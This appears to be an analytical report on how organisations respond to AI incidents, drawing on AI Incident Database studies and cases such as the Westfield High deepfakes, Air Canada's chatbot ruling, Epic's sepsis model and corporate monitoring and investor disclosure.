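With Mani at his side, New Jersey's governor signed a law against deceptive deepfakes on 2 April 2025. Her advocacy partly inspired the law, according to the State of New Jersey's *Governor Murphy Signs Bipartisan Legislation Establishing Civil and Criminal Penalties* (2025). People who make or distribute deepfakes to further another crime can face a fine of up to $30,000 and, as Fortune's *Creating and sharing deepfakes through tools such as OpenAI* (2025) reported, up to five years in prison. The bill at first provided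 only for criminal penalties. Legislators added civil ones in March 2025 on the governor's recommendation, according to the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act establishing civil and criminal penalties* (2025).

**The developer.** The AI Incident Database lists the app ClothOff as the system allegedly involved, its developers as the alleged developer, and unnamed male students as the deployers. In October 2025, a 17-year-old from New Jersey sued the company behind ClothOff, alleging that a classmate had used the app on a photo of her in 2023. The Manis are not part of that suit. According to the publication Indicator, ClothOff denied outright that its service could make child sexual abuse material, calling this "technically impossible", and compared the criticism to the reaction when Photoshop first came out. The suit may be hard to pursue because the company is registered in the British Virgin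 Islands and the two people named as its developers are in Belarus.

The school neither built the app nor used it to make the images, so its statements were not official responses under AIID's 2022 definition. Outside actors did a great deal, including changing state law, but Richards and colleagues mention no compensation for the girls.

The case also shows how much a study can miss if it uses only one article per entry. The AI Incident Database (AIID) linked 57 reports to the incident. One of them, Audacy's *AI-generated nude images of female students at NJ high school* (2023), mentions a community outcry and a police investigation in its full headline. The first report in the record is about the principal's letter. An article from that week could mention the school's first steps and perhaps the police, but not the later lawsuit, bill in Congress or state law.

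Other schools reacted very differently to the same kind of abuse, and their response depended heavily on whether local officials thought the matter was theirs to deal with. Singer reports that administrators in Beverly Hills, California, contacted the police in February 2024 after learning that five boys had made and shared such images. They warned the whole district about an "Appalling Misuse of Artificial Intelligence", and two weeks later the school board approved the expulsion of five students. When a detective asked why Issaquah High School, near Seattle, had not reported the incident there, an assistant principal asked what she was supposed to report.

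### Five kinds of failure compared

Popchanovska's team also traced the responses to five kinds of failure. They took the cases from 50 articles they had found by searching for terms such as "hallucinations" and the names of chatbots, so all five kinds involve generative AI and the cases are not a representative sample. The table gives the main case or cases for each kind.

| Failure | Reported action by the organisation using or supplying the AI | Reported action by outside actors |
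|---|---|---|
| American lawyers cite court cases that do not exist | A Utah law firm dismissed the clerk who had prepared the filing | Courts fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered two firms in a Californian case to pay the defence $31,000 |
| ChatGPT allegedly gives a 16-year-old information about suicide before his death | OpenAI said it was working on stronger protections for teenagers and easier access to emergency services | His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive |
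| ChatGPT falsely states that a Norwegian man killed two of his sons | OpenAI's model began to search current news when looking for information | The campaign group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority |
| The news site CNET publishes AI-written articles with errors | CNET corrected more than half of them, and its owner paused AI-generated articles | None |
| Air Canada's chatbot misinforms a customer about bereavement fares | The airline admitted the error and promised to update the chatbot, but did not grant the refund | A Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay about C$812 |

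Only two of the five cases involved payments, and a court or tribunal ordered both. In the clearer example, Air Canada acknowledged that its chatbot had been wrong but still did not pay. It argued before the tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, and the airline said it would comply with the decision.

In the legal cases, courts acted against the lawyers who had relied on AI tools, and the entries report no change by the companies that supplied those tools. At CNET, the publisher handled most of the response itself. It told staff in January that it would stop using AI to write articles, but in February it was reportedly preparing to start again, so the pause may not have lasted. The response an entry records can therefore depend on when its source article was published.

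A failure can be costly even if nobody takes action against the company, as happened with Google's Bard, which the team groups with Air Canada's chatbot. In a promotional video, Bard wrongly said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by up to 9% in a day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. Google announced a programme of outside testers. The team did not count the fall in the share price as a response, which is sensible because the investors who sold were not trying to correct Bard or compensate anyone.

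Tracing the cases by hand also exposed mistakes in the automatic labels. One entry about the Norwegian man is labeled as restricting a system, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news summary tool in the UK. The CNET entries lack this label, although CNET's owner did pause its AI-generated articles. Such errors may partly cancel out across thousands of entries, but finding out what happened after a particular failure requires reading the articles.

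## Is it clear whose failure it was, and does clarity bring a response?

Richards and colleagues found that both the developer and the deployer were known in 71.5% of the 962 incidents they downloaded from the AI Incident Database (AIID) in March 2025. Their figures can't establish their other conclusion, that knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. This is mainly because the "responses" to incidents with no known culprit came from people other than those responsible.

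### Whom the records name

| What the record identifies | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Developer and deployer, which are the same organisation | Almost 45% |
| Developer and deployer, which are different organisations | About 27% |
| Only one of the two | About 19% |
| Neither | 9.4% |

The two middle rows follow from Richards and colleagues' other figures by subtraction.

Large technology companies account for much of the first row. Richards and colleagues listed 16 prominent names, including Google, Tesla and OpenAI. At least one of them developed or deployed the system in 35% of all incidents, and in 68% of those where the same organisation did both. Such companies are easy to identify because they sell the product under their own name.

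The developer of an AI system is harder to identify when people did not choose to use the system. Richards and colleagues use "participants" for people who have to deal with an AI system to do something else, such as apply for a job. Among incidents that harmed participants, the developer was a third party in 25% and could not be identified in 32%.

Neither party was known in about 90 incidents, and 80% of these involved deepfakes. In one, an anonymous caller used a synthetic copy of a man's voice to ask his parents in Canada for legal fees. In many of the others, somebody posted images on social media under a pseudonym without saying where they came from. Richards and colleagues point out that the platforms thus help hide both the person responsible and the tool, yet public debate and new laws have focused almost entirely on the person.

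"Unknown" means that editors had not identified a party when the data was downloaded, and the label can change. Richards and colleagues counted the fake nude images at Westfield High School among the incidents with neither party known, but the current AIID record has an entry for both.

### Why MIT reports far more unknown developers

By contrast, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Alleged Developers* reports that the developer is unknown in "almost a half" of reported incidents. Its data come from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which reclassifies AIID's incidents.

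The results differ partly because MIT's statement concerns the developer alone, whereas the 9.4% covers only incidents in which both the developer and the deployer are unknown. The comparable figure from Richards and colleagues depends on how often the developer was the missing party when they could identify only one, but it must lie between 9.4% and 28.5%, which is still well short of half.

The archive has also changed since March 2025. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer, and that deepfake video now appears in more incidents than autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, told Booth that when a scam circulates on Facebook or Instagram, reporters name Meta but not the tool the scammers used. Scams have become a large part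 of the archive. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* attributes 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57% of incidents from 2025. Of the 426 incidents in this group, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

Growth can't explain the whole gap, though. If 426 incidents were 35% of the total, MIT had classified about 1,200. The undated statement about developers may come from the same time. If so, even if we start from the highest figure compatible with Richards and colleagues' data and assume that every incident added since March 2025 had an unknown developer, the share would be below 45%. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents. For almost half of those to have an unknown developer, about three-quarters of the incidents added since March 2025 would need to have one.

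The rest probably comes from how each team counted. One likely source is the placeholder names in the AI Incident Database (AIID), which has entries for "Deepfake technology developers" and "Unnamed deepfake technology developers" as well as plain "Unknown". Richards and colleagues describe their data cleaning as limited. They counted "unknown-hacker" as unknown, but any vaguer labels they missed would have been counted as known developers.

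MIT's page also leaves the denominator unclear. It says that OpenAI accounts for 14% of incidents, but only among those whose developer is one of the ten most frequently reported. If "unknown" was one of those ten and the "almost a half" figure uses the same restricted total, that figure leaves out every incident involving a less common developer and overstates the unknown share.

MIT has not published a check of the developer figure either. For its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the MIT AI Risk Initiative compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. The test covered severity, cause, type of risk and legal risk level, but not the developer's identity. Booth's "more than a third" is the safest of the published figures for recent incidents, because Booth at least states which years it covers.

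### Do named organisations draw more responses?

Richards and colleagues base their conclusion on two comparisons. Incidents in which one organisation was both developer and deployer make up 45% of the archive but only 33% (about 16) of the 48 incidents with a tagged response. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer is known make up 9.4% of the archive but 29% (about 14) of the 48.

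| Whom the record identifies | Incidents | With a tagged response | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation in both roles | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |
| Two different parties, or only one party | 439 | 18 | 4.1% |
| Nobody | 90 | 14 | 15% |

If tagged responses were spread evenly, about 22 of the 48 would fall in the first row, where one organisation has both roles. Only 16 do, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide a little more than one time in ten. The gap also arises because the third row, where nobody is known, makes up so much of the total. Without that row, 34 tagged incidents remain, and we would expect one organisation to have both roles in about 17 of them. The actual number is 16. These figures show no sign that companies that build and run their own systems are less responsive than others.

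Chance would produce the excess in the third row less than one time in a thousand. However, those responses came from outsiders, and if we counted only official statements, the third row would contain zero by definition. The table therefore compares how often outsiders responded to one kind of incident with how often anyone, including a company spokesperson, responded to another.

Richards and colleagues suggest that people mobilised over these incidents because they had no other recourse. That fits Westfield, where the Manis complained of having none. But four-fifths of the incidents with no known culprit involve deepfakes, so the data can't separate the effect of an unknown culprit from the effect of the subject. Fake nude images of schoolgirls would probably have caused an outcry even if everyone had known from the start who made them. One could test this by comparing responses to deepfakes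 with known and unknown makers.

A response can itself lead to identification, which is a further problem with using AIID to ask whether identification leads to a response. A company that comments on an incident tells reporters and editors that its system was involved, and it might never have entered the record if it had stayed silent. This should make named organisations look more responsive than they are.

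In some of the most telling cases, it was clear whom to ask, but little happened. Government bodies were the deployers in 37% of the incidents with two different known parties, and a third of those concerned the police. Richards and colleagues found one tagged response among them, attached to two incidents, about new rules for facial recognition in Detroit. It came after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, and it proposed more safeguards while defending the technology as beneficial. They warn that a small group of editors submitted many of the police cases, so the archive may exaggerate how common these are. That doesn't explain why the cases drew so few responses.

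### When one firm builds and another deploys

AIID's two roles simplify what can be a long chain of parties. In slides for NIST titled *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, Thompson distinguishes suppliers of computing infrastructure, developers of general-purpose models, specialised developers, deployers and users. Thompson lists who among them should act after an incident as an open question.

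Richards and colleagues think that large developers may escape attention when other businesses deploy their language models. One such incident involved an AI-generated sitcom that Twitch temporarily banned for transphobic and homophobic dialogue. They report finding no responses from large technology companies in such incidents. However, their appendix lists Microsoft's blog post about Bing Chat among responses to incidents with a different developer and deployer. Microsoft, the deployer, is itself a large technology company, so they may not have had this case in mind. Three better-documented incidents show how responsibility shifts between developer and deployer.

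Epic Systems sells American hospitals a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a severe and often fatal reaction to infection. Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They excluded predictions made after a clinician had already intervened, when a warning is of little use. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, the model sorted patients correctly by risk 63% of the time, while Epic's fact sheet listed 76% to 83%.

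Epic replied that customers could tailor the model, which moved part of the responsibility to the hospitals. The reply has some merit. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes later research in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, so it is reasonable to expect a hospital to check how a model performs on its own patients. But the same finding counts against Epic, because a fact sheet that gives a single accuracy range will mislead any hospital whose patients differ from those used to calculate it.

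Epic had pointed to its customers' settings, but it changed its own sepsis model in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports an email in which a spokesperson described the work.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 123* lists Epic as the developer and the University of Michigan Hospital as the deployer. The hospital, whose staff exposed the problem, therefore counts as a "responsible organisation". Both roles count as known, even though the record omits the hundreds of other hospitals and health systems that used the model.

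In November 2023 the website Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated had published product reviews by authors who did not seem to exist. Futurism found the portrait of one of them, "Drew Ortiz", on a site that sells AI-generated pictures (Fortune, 2023). The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, removed the material after Futurism sent questions.

In a statement printed in Gizmodo's *Sports Illustrated Allegedly Dupes Readers With Fake AI-Created Writers*, the magazine's publisher called the report of AI-generated articles "not accurate" and named AdVon Commerce as the supplier of the reviews. The publisher told Front Office Sports that AdVon had assured it that humans wrote the articles, but had let the writers use pen names. This left AdVon to answer for who wrote the articles, but the publisher was still responsible for publishing them under the magazine's name, with biographies of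 people who were not real.

Richards and colleagues class the magazine's statement as only a reply to journalists. But according to Santa Clara University, the magazine also posted a clarification on X, and Richards and colleagues counted Google's X post about Gemini as official. A stronger reason to exclude the magazine's statement is that it mostly denied the allegation.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 616* lists the developer as "Unknown", even though the press had named AdVon from the first day. The editors had grounds for this, since AdVon supplied articles, not an AI system, and the publisher said that AdVon denied using AI to write them. Still, any count of unknown developers will include this case, in which the supplier was publicly known.

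In November 2022, on the day a grandparent died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. It also linked to a page on the same website that said the policy did not cover trips already taken. Moffatt paid for two full-price flights and applied for a partial refund. In February 2023 an airline representative admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

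Air Canada's best-known argument, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, is a paraphrase from the Civil Resolution Tribunal's ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers spelled out what this implied and called it "a remarkable submission".

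Rivers answered that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was more trustworthy than another. He found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had failed to take reasonable care and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Damages made up C$650.88 of the award, and the rest was interest and fees.

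Moffatt never had to find out who built the chatbot. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, and the ruling names no developer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 639* nevertheless lists both "Air Canada" and "Air Canada website chatbot" as developer and deployer. Listing the chatbot as a responsible party resembles the argument that Rivers rejected. Because Air Canada appears in both roles, a count based on these fields would include the case among those in which one organisation built and ran the system, although nobody has shown that Air Canada built the chatbot.

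A dispute over who built the chatbot could have made the Air Canada case much harder. In National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, Canadian lawyers consider what would happen if a company in Air Canada's position brought in the developer as a third party. The developer would probably blame the buyer for training the system badly. One lawyer compares this to an employer and a staffing agency blaming each other for a bad temporary worker. Another says it is an open question whether a developer owes any duty of care to a customer with whom it has no contract. The magazine adds that, according to the airline, the chatbot predated generative AI, so the ruling settles less about newer systems than much of the coverage implied.

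For the person harmed, then, having one party who is legally answerable can matter more than knowing each party's share of the blame. The tribunal dealt with the airline because the airline had the relationship with the customer, and any dispute between the airline and a supplier could be settled later.

### Harmed organisations and harmed users

Richards and colleagues also suggest that, when no regulation applies, organisations get fuller responses than individual users do. Their evidence, which they call tentative, is mainly a comparison of two failures by Microsoft. The company published a blog post after its chatbot Tay abused people on Twitter in 2016, but opened an investigation after harming *The Guardian* in 2023.

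In the second incident, Microsoft's news service displayed an AI-generated poll next to a *Guardian* article about the death of Lilie James, a young woman in Australia. The poll asked readers whether she had died by murder, suicide or accident. Some readers blamed the newspaper and the article's author. Anna Bateson, the chief executive of Guardian Media Group, complained to Microsoft's president.

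Microsoft announced the investigation in just a two-sentence reply to a reporter's email, which The Verge's *Microsoft AI inserted a distasteful poll into a news report* (2023) prints in full. A general manager wrote that Microsoft had switched off its polls on all news articles, was "investigating the cause of the inappropriate content" and was taking steps to prevent a repeat. Under Richards and colleagues' rules, this reply is an indirect acknowledgement, whereas the blog post about Tay is one of their five official responses. Microsoft also eventually withdrew the Tay chatbot for good.

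Bateson did not get everything she wanted, either. Axios' *Microsoft launches probe after AI poll on woman's death sparks blowback* (2023) reports that she asked Microsoft to add a note to the poll taking full responsibility and to promise not to use experimental AI alongside *Guardian* journalism without approval. Microsoft's statement to reporters neither took full responsibility nor made that promise.

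The two incidents also differ in other ways. They are seven years apart, and turning off polls costs a company far less than repairing a chatbot. *The Guardian* licensed its journalism to Microsoft, which gave it leverage, and it could publicise its own complaint. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 612* lists both the newspaper and James's family as harmed. With only one incident on each side, we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

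The wider data include only seven tagged incidents in which users were harmed and one organisation had both roles. In three of these, authorities held the company to account, in some cases under existing trading or data law. In the other four, including Tay, the responses were mostly thin, ranging from an acknowledgement to temporarily disabling a feature. This suggests that a law helps users when there is somebody to enforce it, although seven incidents are again very few. Richards and colleagues had already coded all 962 incidents by who was harmed, including organisations, so they could have compared response rates directly, but they don't report that comparison.

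The victim's identity may also affect whom the press blames. Richards and colleagues reviewed 41 Tesla crashes and noticed more controversy when the car hit an emergency vehicle. After one struck a parked police car in California, a journalist asked why Tesla was allowed to sell a system that it admitted was unfinished. In other crashes involving automated cars, commentators have tended to blame the human driver. But Richards and colleagues describe the tone of coverage without giving counts, and more criticism of Tesla does not necessarily mean that the company responded better.

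### The owner inside the company

Even when public records name the company responsible, they seldom identify who inside it was supposed to prevent the failure, notice it or fix it. The people named are usually those who spoke for the company, such as the general manager who answered The Verge. That reply does not indicate whether the manager was also in charge of the polls.

*Sports Illustrated* comes closest to an exception. The Arena Group dismissed its chief operating officer and its president, and then its chief executive, Ross Levinsohn. AIID's editors tagged many reports of these dismissals as responses. But the board cited operational efficiency as its reason for removing Levinsohn, and a new majority owner was replacing the company's leadership anyway. The reports in the record connect the dismissals to the fake authors mostly through timing. They don't establish who approved the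 arrangement with AdVon or whose job it was to check the reviews.

Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, argues that in some companies nobody is responsible for an AI agent's failures. In ordinary software development, the team that owns a feature also owns its faults. When an AI agent takes a harmful action by itself, the cause might lie with the model, the person who wrote its instructions, whoever maintains its tools or the manager who approved it. Iyer recommends naming an owner for each point where these responsibilities meet, including where one team's AI output becomes another team's input.

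The argument is plausible, but Iyer derives it from assumptions rather than from a study of real teams. Iyer scored how well three model types of team would detect, contain and escalate a set of invented failures. The main result is that teams built around AI leave more serious failures uncovered, but this depends on the premise that such teams lack named owners for these meeting points. Iyer acknowledges this and shows that the result does not hold without that premise.

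Iyer tries to support the premise by matching each type of failure to a public incident, and uses the Air Canada ruling for unclear ownership. But the ruling is irrelevant to ownership, because Rivers was deciding whether the airline was answerable to a customer. He didn't need to ask which team maintained the chatbot or whether anyone had compared its answers with the bereavement page.

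## Who discovers the failure first?

In published accounts, people outside the responsible organisation nearly always notice an AI failure first. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and found that an organisation's own monitoring had detected only 24 (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings exposed the other 456.

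They also judged that organisations had complied at least partly with the monitoring rule in the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in 87.5% of the internally detected incidents but only 5.3% of the rest. This result is much weaker than the first, because they based their judgement of compliance partly on how each incident was detected.

### From 1,365 records to 480

Mumtaz and colleagues started with 1,365 AIID records and kept only incidents from 2020 to 2026, when governments were turning general principles for AI into specific duties. An automated text search and a manual review left 1,123 that seemed relevant to how organisations oversee AI systems in use. Excluding cases of malicious misuse and pure misinformation cut the sample to 568. Two more rounds of manual review removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other marginal cases.

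These exclusions suit the question. Scammers don't monitor their tools for harm to the public, so including scams would have raised the share of outside discoveries without revealing anything about how companies behave.

The team then used software to search each incident's reports and metadata for signs of compliance with nine provisions. Four come from binding EU laws, the AI Act and the GDPR. The other five come from NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and this report uses the team's summaries of those five.

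| Source | Provision | What the software looked for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Article 72: monitoring after release | The detection method and words about monitoring |
| EU AI Act | Article 73: reporting serious incidents | A severity flag and evidence of reporting |
| NIST framework | Monitoring | Evidence of monitoring |
| NIST framework | Response | Words about remediation or correction |
| NIST framework | Communication | Words about disclosure or transparency |
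| NIST framework | Withdrawal | Words about recall, suspension or shutdown |
| NIST framework | Accountability | Words about responsibility or investigation |
| GDPR | Article 22: automated decisions | Words about human oversight or explanation |
| GDPR | Articles 33–34: data breaches | Words about notification or reporting |

Mumtaz and colleagues used software to rate each incident as compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence under each provision they considered applicable. They stress that these ratings are not legal judgements. They left comparison with experts' ratings to future research, so nobody knows how often the software was wrong.

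Keywords only roughly indicate what an organisation did. For example, an article about a police investigation contains the word "investigation" but may have no information about who is accountable inside the company.

The same problem affects the study's most encouraging result, that 57.5% of incidents involved a recall, suspension or removal of the system. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* found restrictions or withdrawals in only about a fifth to a quarter of the entries it classified. Some of this difference is expected, because that study read one article per entry and included deepfakes and scams, where there is often no product to recall. But an article can also mention suspension because a campaigner demanded it or an employer suspended a member of staff. Even if the 57.5% is accurate, Mumtaz and colleagues note that most withdrawals came after the harm and under outside pressure.

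### A contrast built into the coding

The 87.5% is 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents, and the 5.3% is 24 of the 456 others. Mumtaz and colleagues call this a 17-fold difference and their most consequential finding.

The gap can't be taken at face value because, as the first row of the table shows, the detection method itself counts as evidence of monitoring under Article 72. An incident qualifies automatically if the company's monitoring caught the failure, but if a customer caught it, the incident qualifies only if the coverage mentions monitoring. Even if all 480 organisations monitored their systems equally well, and it was only by chance that they caught some failures before anyone else did, this coding would still produce a large gap.

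A statistical test showed that a gap this wide would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, but the test doesn't address whether the definition created the gap. Still, the detection method can't have settled every case, because three of the 24 internally detected incidents did not count as even partly compliant. Mumtaz and colleagues do not explain what those three lacked, so we can't tell how much of the gap the definition created.

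They also point to a similar pattern under the NIST framework, where 95.8% of internally detected incidents showed high or moderate alignment, against 58.1% of the others. They treat this as support from an independent framework, but the two measures probably rest on largely the same evidence. The NIST provisions also include monitoring, which the software found in 45 incidents (9.4%), the same number that complied at least partly with Article 72 (21 plus 24).

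It is also unclear how the team determined who detected each failure. They list the detection method among AIID's structured data, but the database's editorial manual has no field for it. They may have taken it from another classification scheme linked to the records, or inferred it from the articles. The split between 24 and 456 depends on how they determined this, so even the simpler finding is less precise than it looks.

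A company can monitor its systems carefully and still miss a failure, or it can notice the failure and say nothing until a reporter asks about it. A fair test would therefore look for evidence of monitoring that predates the incident, such as an audit or the company's technical documentation. The team could also have done a quicker check with the existing data. Because they coded withdrawals without using the detection method, they could have compared how often organisations withdrew a system in each detection group. They don't report that comparison.

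Mumtaz and colleagues raise two other objections themselves. Organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general, so the monitoring itself might not make the difference. AIID also probably misses many failures that companies found and fixed before anyone else knew. Those omissions would inflate the share of outside discoveries and make the 24 an unusually well-governed group.

Even so, they use the 24 to suggest that compliance with the EU AI Act could rise from below 10% to above 85% if organisations adopted internal monitoring. They warn against treating this as a causal estimate. It isn't much use as a rough forecast either, because it repeats the 87.5% and so has the same problem with the definition.

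### Missing evidence and rules not yet in force

Mumtaz and colleagues classed 77.1% of the incidents as non-compliant with Article 72 of the AI Act because they found no evidence of monitoring. But a news story about a chatbot that misled a customer seldom describes how the company checks it. The team meant to keep missing evidence separate from non-compliance, but they were much less cautious about this for the AI Act than for the GDPR. They put 92.2% of the 219 incidents to which they thought the GDPR applied in the "insufficient evidence" group.

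They found no documented data-protection impact assessment for 99.6% of incidents. The GDPR requires organisations to assess the risks before they process personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk, but not to publish the assessment. A reporter may never see one and has little reason to mention it. The figure therefore shows that press coverage rarely mentions these assessments, but it can't be used to tell how many organisations failed to carry one out.

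The 99.6% seems to include 261 incidents to which the team itself judged that the GDPR did not apply. The 0.4% with evidence fits two incidents out of all 480, but no whole number out of the remaining 219. Impact assessments are also missing from the list of nine provisions, so it is unclear what the software looked for.

Mumtaz and colleagues argue that missing documentation weakens public accountability whether or not the work was done. That is reasonable, since the public can't judge an assessment it has never seen. But they also list impact assessments as "99.6% absent" and recommend reforms on that basis, although missing documentation doesn't show that the assessments were never done. Researchers would have to ask the organisations or the data protection authorities to find out.

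None of the 480 incidents could have breached Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act, because those articles did not yet apply when the study appeared in May 2026. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, changed the timetable for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for the rules on stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

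It is less clear whether the two articles apply in the meantime. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes a postponement of three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists both articles as applying to providers of some product-related systems since 2 August 2026. Either way, they took effect too late for the study.

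Many of the systems may never fall under these articles. Before the timetable changed, the European Commission said that high-risk systems already on the market by the start date would be covered only if someone significantly modified them, with a later deadline for those used by public authorities. Article 72 binds only providers of high-risk systems, but the study's percentages for it cover all 480 incidents. "Non-compliant" here means that the coverage showed no sign of a practice that EU law would later require from some AI providers.

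### Who brings incidents to light

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on outside discovery. The study covers 202 AIAAIC incidents from 2023 and 2024 labelled as privacy or ethical issues. Two researchers read the reports independently and met weekly to settle disagreements. They recorded who first revealed each incident to the public.

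| Who revealed the incident | Incidents | Share of the 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and the general public | 76 | 38% |
| Journalists and news organisations | 49 | 24% |
| Police, courts, regulators and other public bodies | 46 | 23% |
| Researchers and fact-checkers | 22 | 11% |
| AI developers, organisations using AI and holders of large datasets | 13 | 6% |
| Whistleblowers and ethical hackers | 5 | 2% |
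| Not specified | 14 | 7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because several parties sometimes revealed an incident together. AI developers account for only six of the 13 incidents in the fifth row.

This result is close to the 5% from AIID, although Hadan and colleagues used a different database and had people read the reports. They also included deepfakes and impersonation, which made up 39% of their incidents, whereas Mumtaz and colleagues removed most such cases. One team's keywords or choice of cases is therefore unlikely to explain why outsiders predominate.

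However, Hadan and colleagues measured disclosure, and the person who discloses a failure may not be the one who discovered it. One whistleblower in their study alleged that an autonomous vehicle company had kept deploying its technology despite knowing about safety problems. If that is true, the company discovered the failure first, but a count of disclosures would include only the insider who made it public.

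Other cases involved no hidden failure. One was a feature in a major operating system that constantly took screenshots so that users could find things they had seen before. The company had designed it to do that, and the incident consisted of outsiders' privacy objections. Including such controversies makes outsiders more likely to appear as the source.

The two studies also share a bias. The databases depend on media coverage and public submissions, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes, and failures that companies repaired privately seldom reach either. Hadan and colleagues' sample also ends in 2024, before the 2026 cases in which AI developers reported on themselves. The findings therefore apply only to published failures, which outsiders usually get the credit for bringing to light.

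### What companies' own alarms catch

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that in 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents (53%), no monitoring alert went off, and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user complaint. Some of those audits and reviews may have been internal, so the 53% can't be read as the share of incidents that outsiders discovered.

Whether automated alerts catch a failure seems to depend on its type. Alerts caught all four infrastructure faults, but were absent in all five incidents where the method of evaluating the AI system was at fault and in eight of 13 involving safety or legal compliance. These groups are small, and the study included only incidents with enough public documentation, which probably favours companies that published their own analysis. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a crashed server is much easier to detect automatically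 than a plausible but harmful answer.

Microsoft's internal records show a very different pattern from press reports. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed the company's incident log from June 2020 to February 2024. Automated monitors detected 61.7% of the incidents involving generative AI, and engineers and customers reported the other 38.3%. Microsoft probably found more than 61.7% itself, since some of the reports came from its own engineers.

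This is consistent with the 5% from AIID, because the log mostly contains slow responses, failed deployments and other service faults that would never count as AI incidents in a public database. But it does show that it would be misleading to conclude from press coverage that companies detect only one in 20 of their own failures.

Microsoft's monitors did worse on generative AI than on its other cloud services, where people reported only 13.7% of incidents. They also raised more false alarms, at 11.0% for generative AI and 3.8% for the other services. Chen and colleagues note that nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of the monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of software.

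Chen and colleagues' category of invalid inference, which includes poor or inappropriate answers from a model, most closely matches the failures in public databases. It made up 14.5% of the severe incidents they examined in detail, and they note that users often identify and report such problems. Outsiders may therefore really be the first to notice many harmful answers, even at a company whose monitoring detects most of its other faults.

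## Do companies report AI failures to their investors?

US-listed companies rarely tell investors about specific AI failures. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Simeon Allmendinger and three colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving these companies and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them (1.7%) to investors. For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company's filings did not mention that type of risk either before or after the incident.

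Every listed company has to publish its securities filings on a regular schedule in one public archive, so a researcher can read all of a company's filings and confirm that they don't mention an incident. This is harder to do with press coverage. The company may still have discussed the incident elsewhere, such as in a blog post or on a call with analysts.

### What the law asks for

A company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) files an annual report (usually Form 10-K), quarterly reports (Form 10-Q), and a Form 8-K when something important happens in between. The annual report includes a Risk Factors section. Companies can be held liable for false statements and misleading half-truths in these documents, so they have more reason to be accurate there than in a press release.

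Companies must disclose only "material" risks. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins quotes the Supreme Court's test, under which a risk is material if there is "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider ...". Courts weigh an uncertain event by how likely it is and how large its effects would be. Harm to a member of the public is therefore material only if it could matter to investors, for instance through a lawsuit, a fine or lost sales.

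Some people want companies to report not only what matters to investors but also harm to others, even if it never costs the company anything. This standard is known as double materiality. SEC Chairman Atkins rejects it, saying it has no basis in the case law. In December 2025 he also rebuffed an advisory committee's preliminary proposal to make companies define AI and report how they use it and how their boards oversee it. He argued that existing rules require companies to report anything material, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025).

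Publishing safety information for investors can help other people too. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

### Matching incidents to warnings

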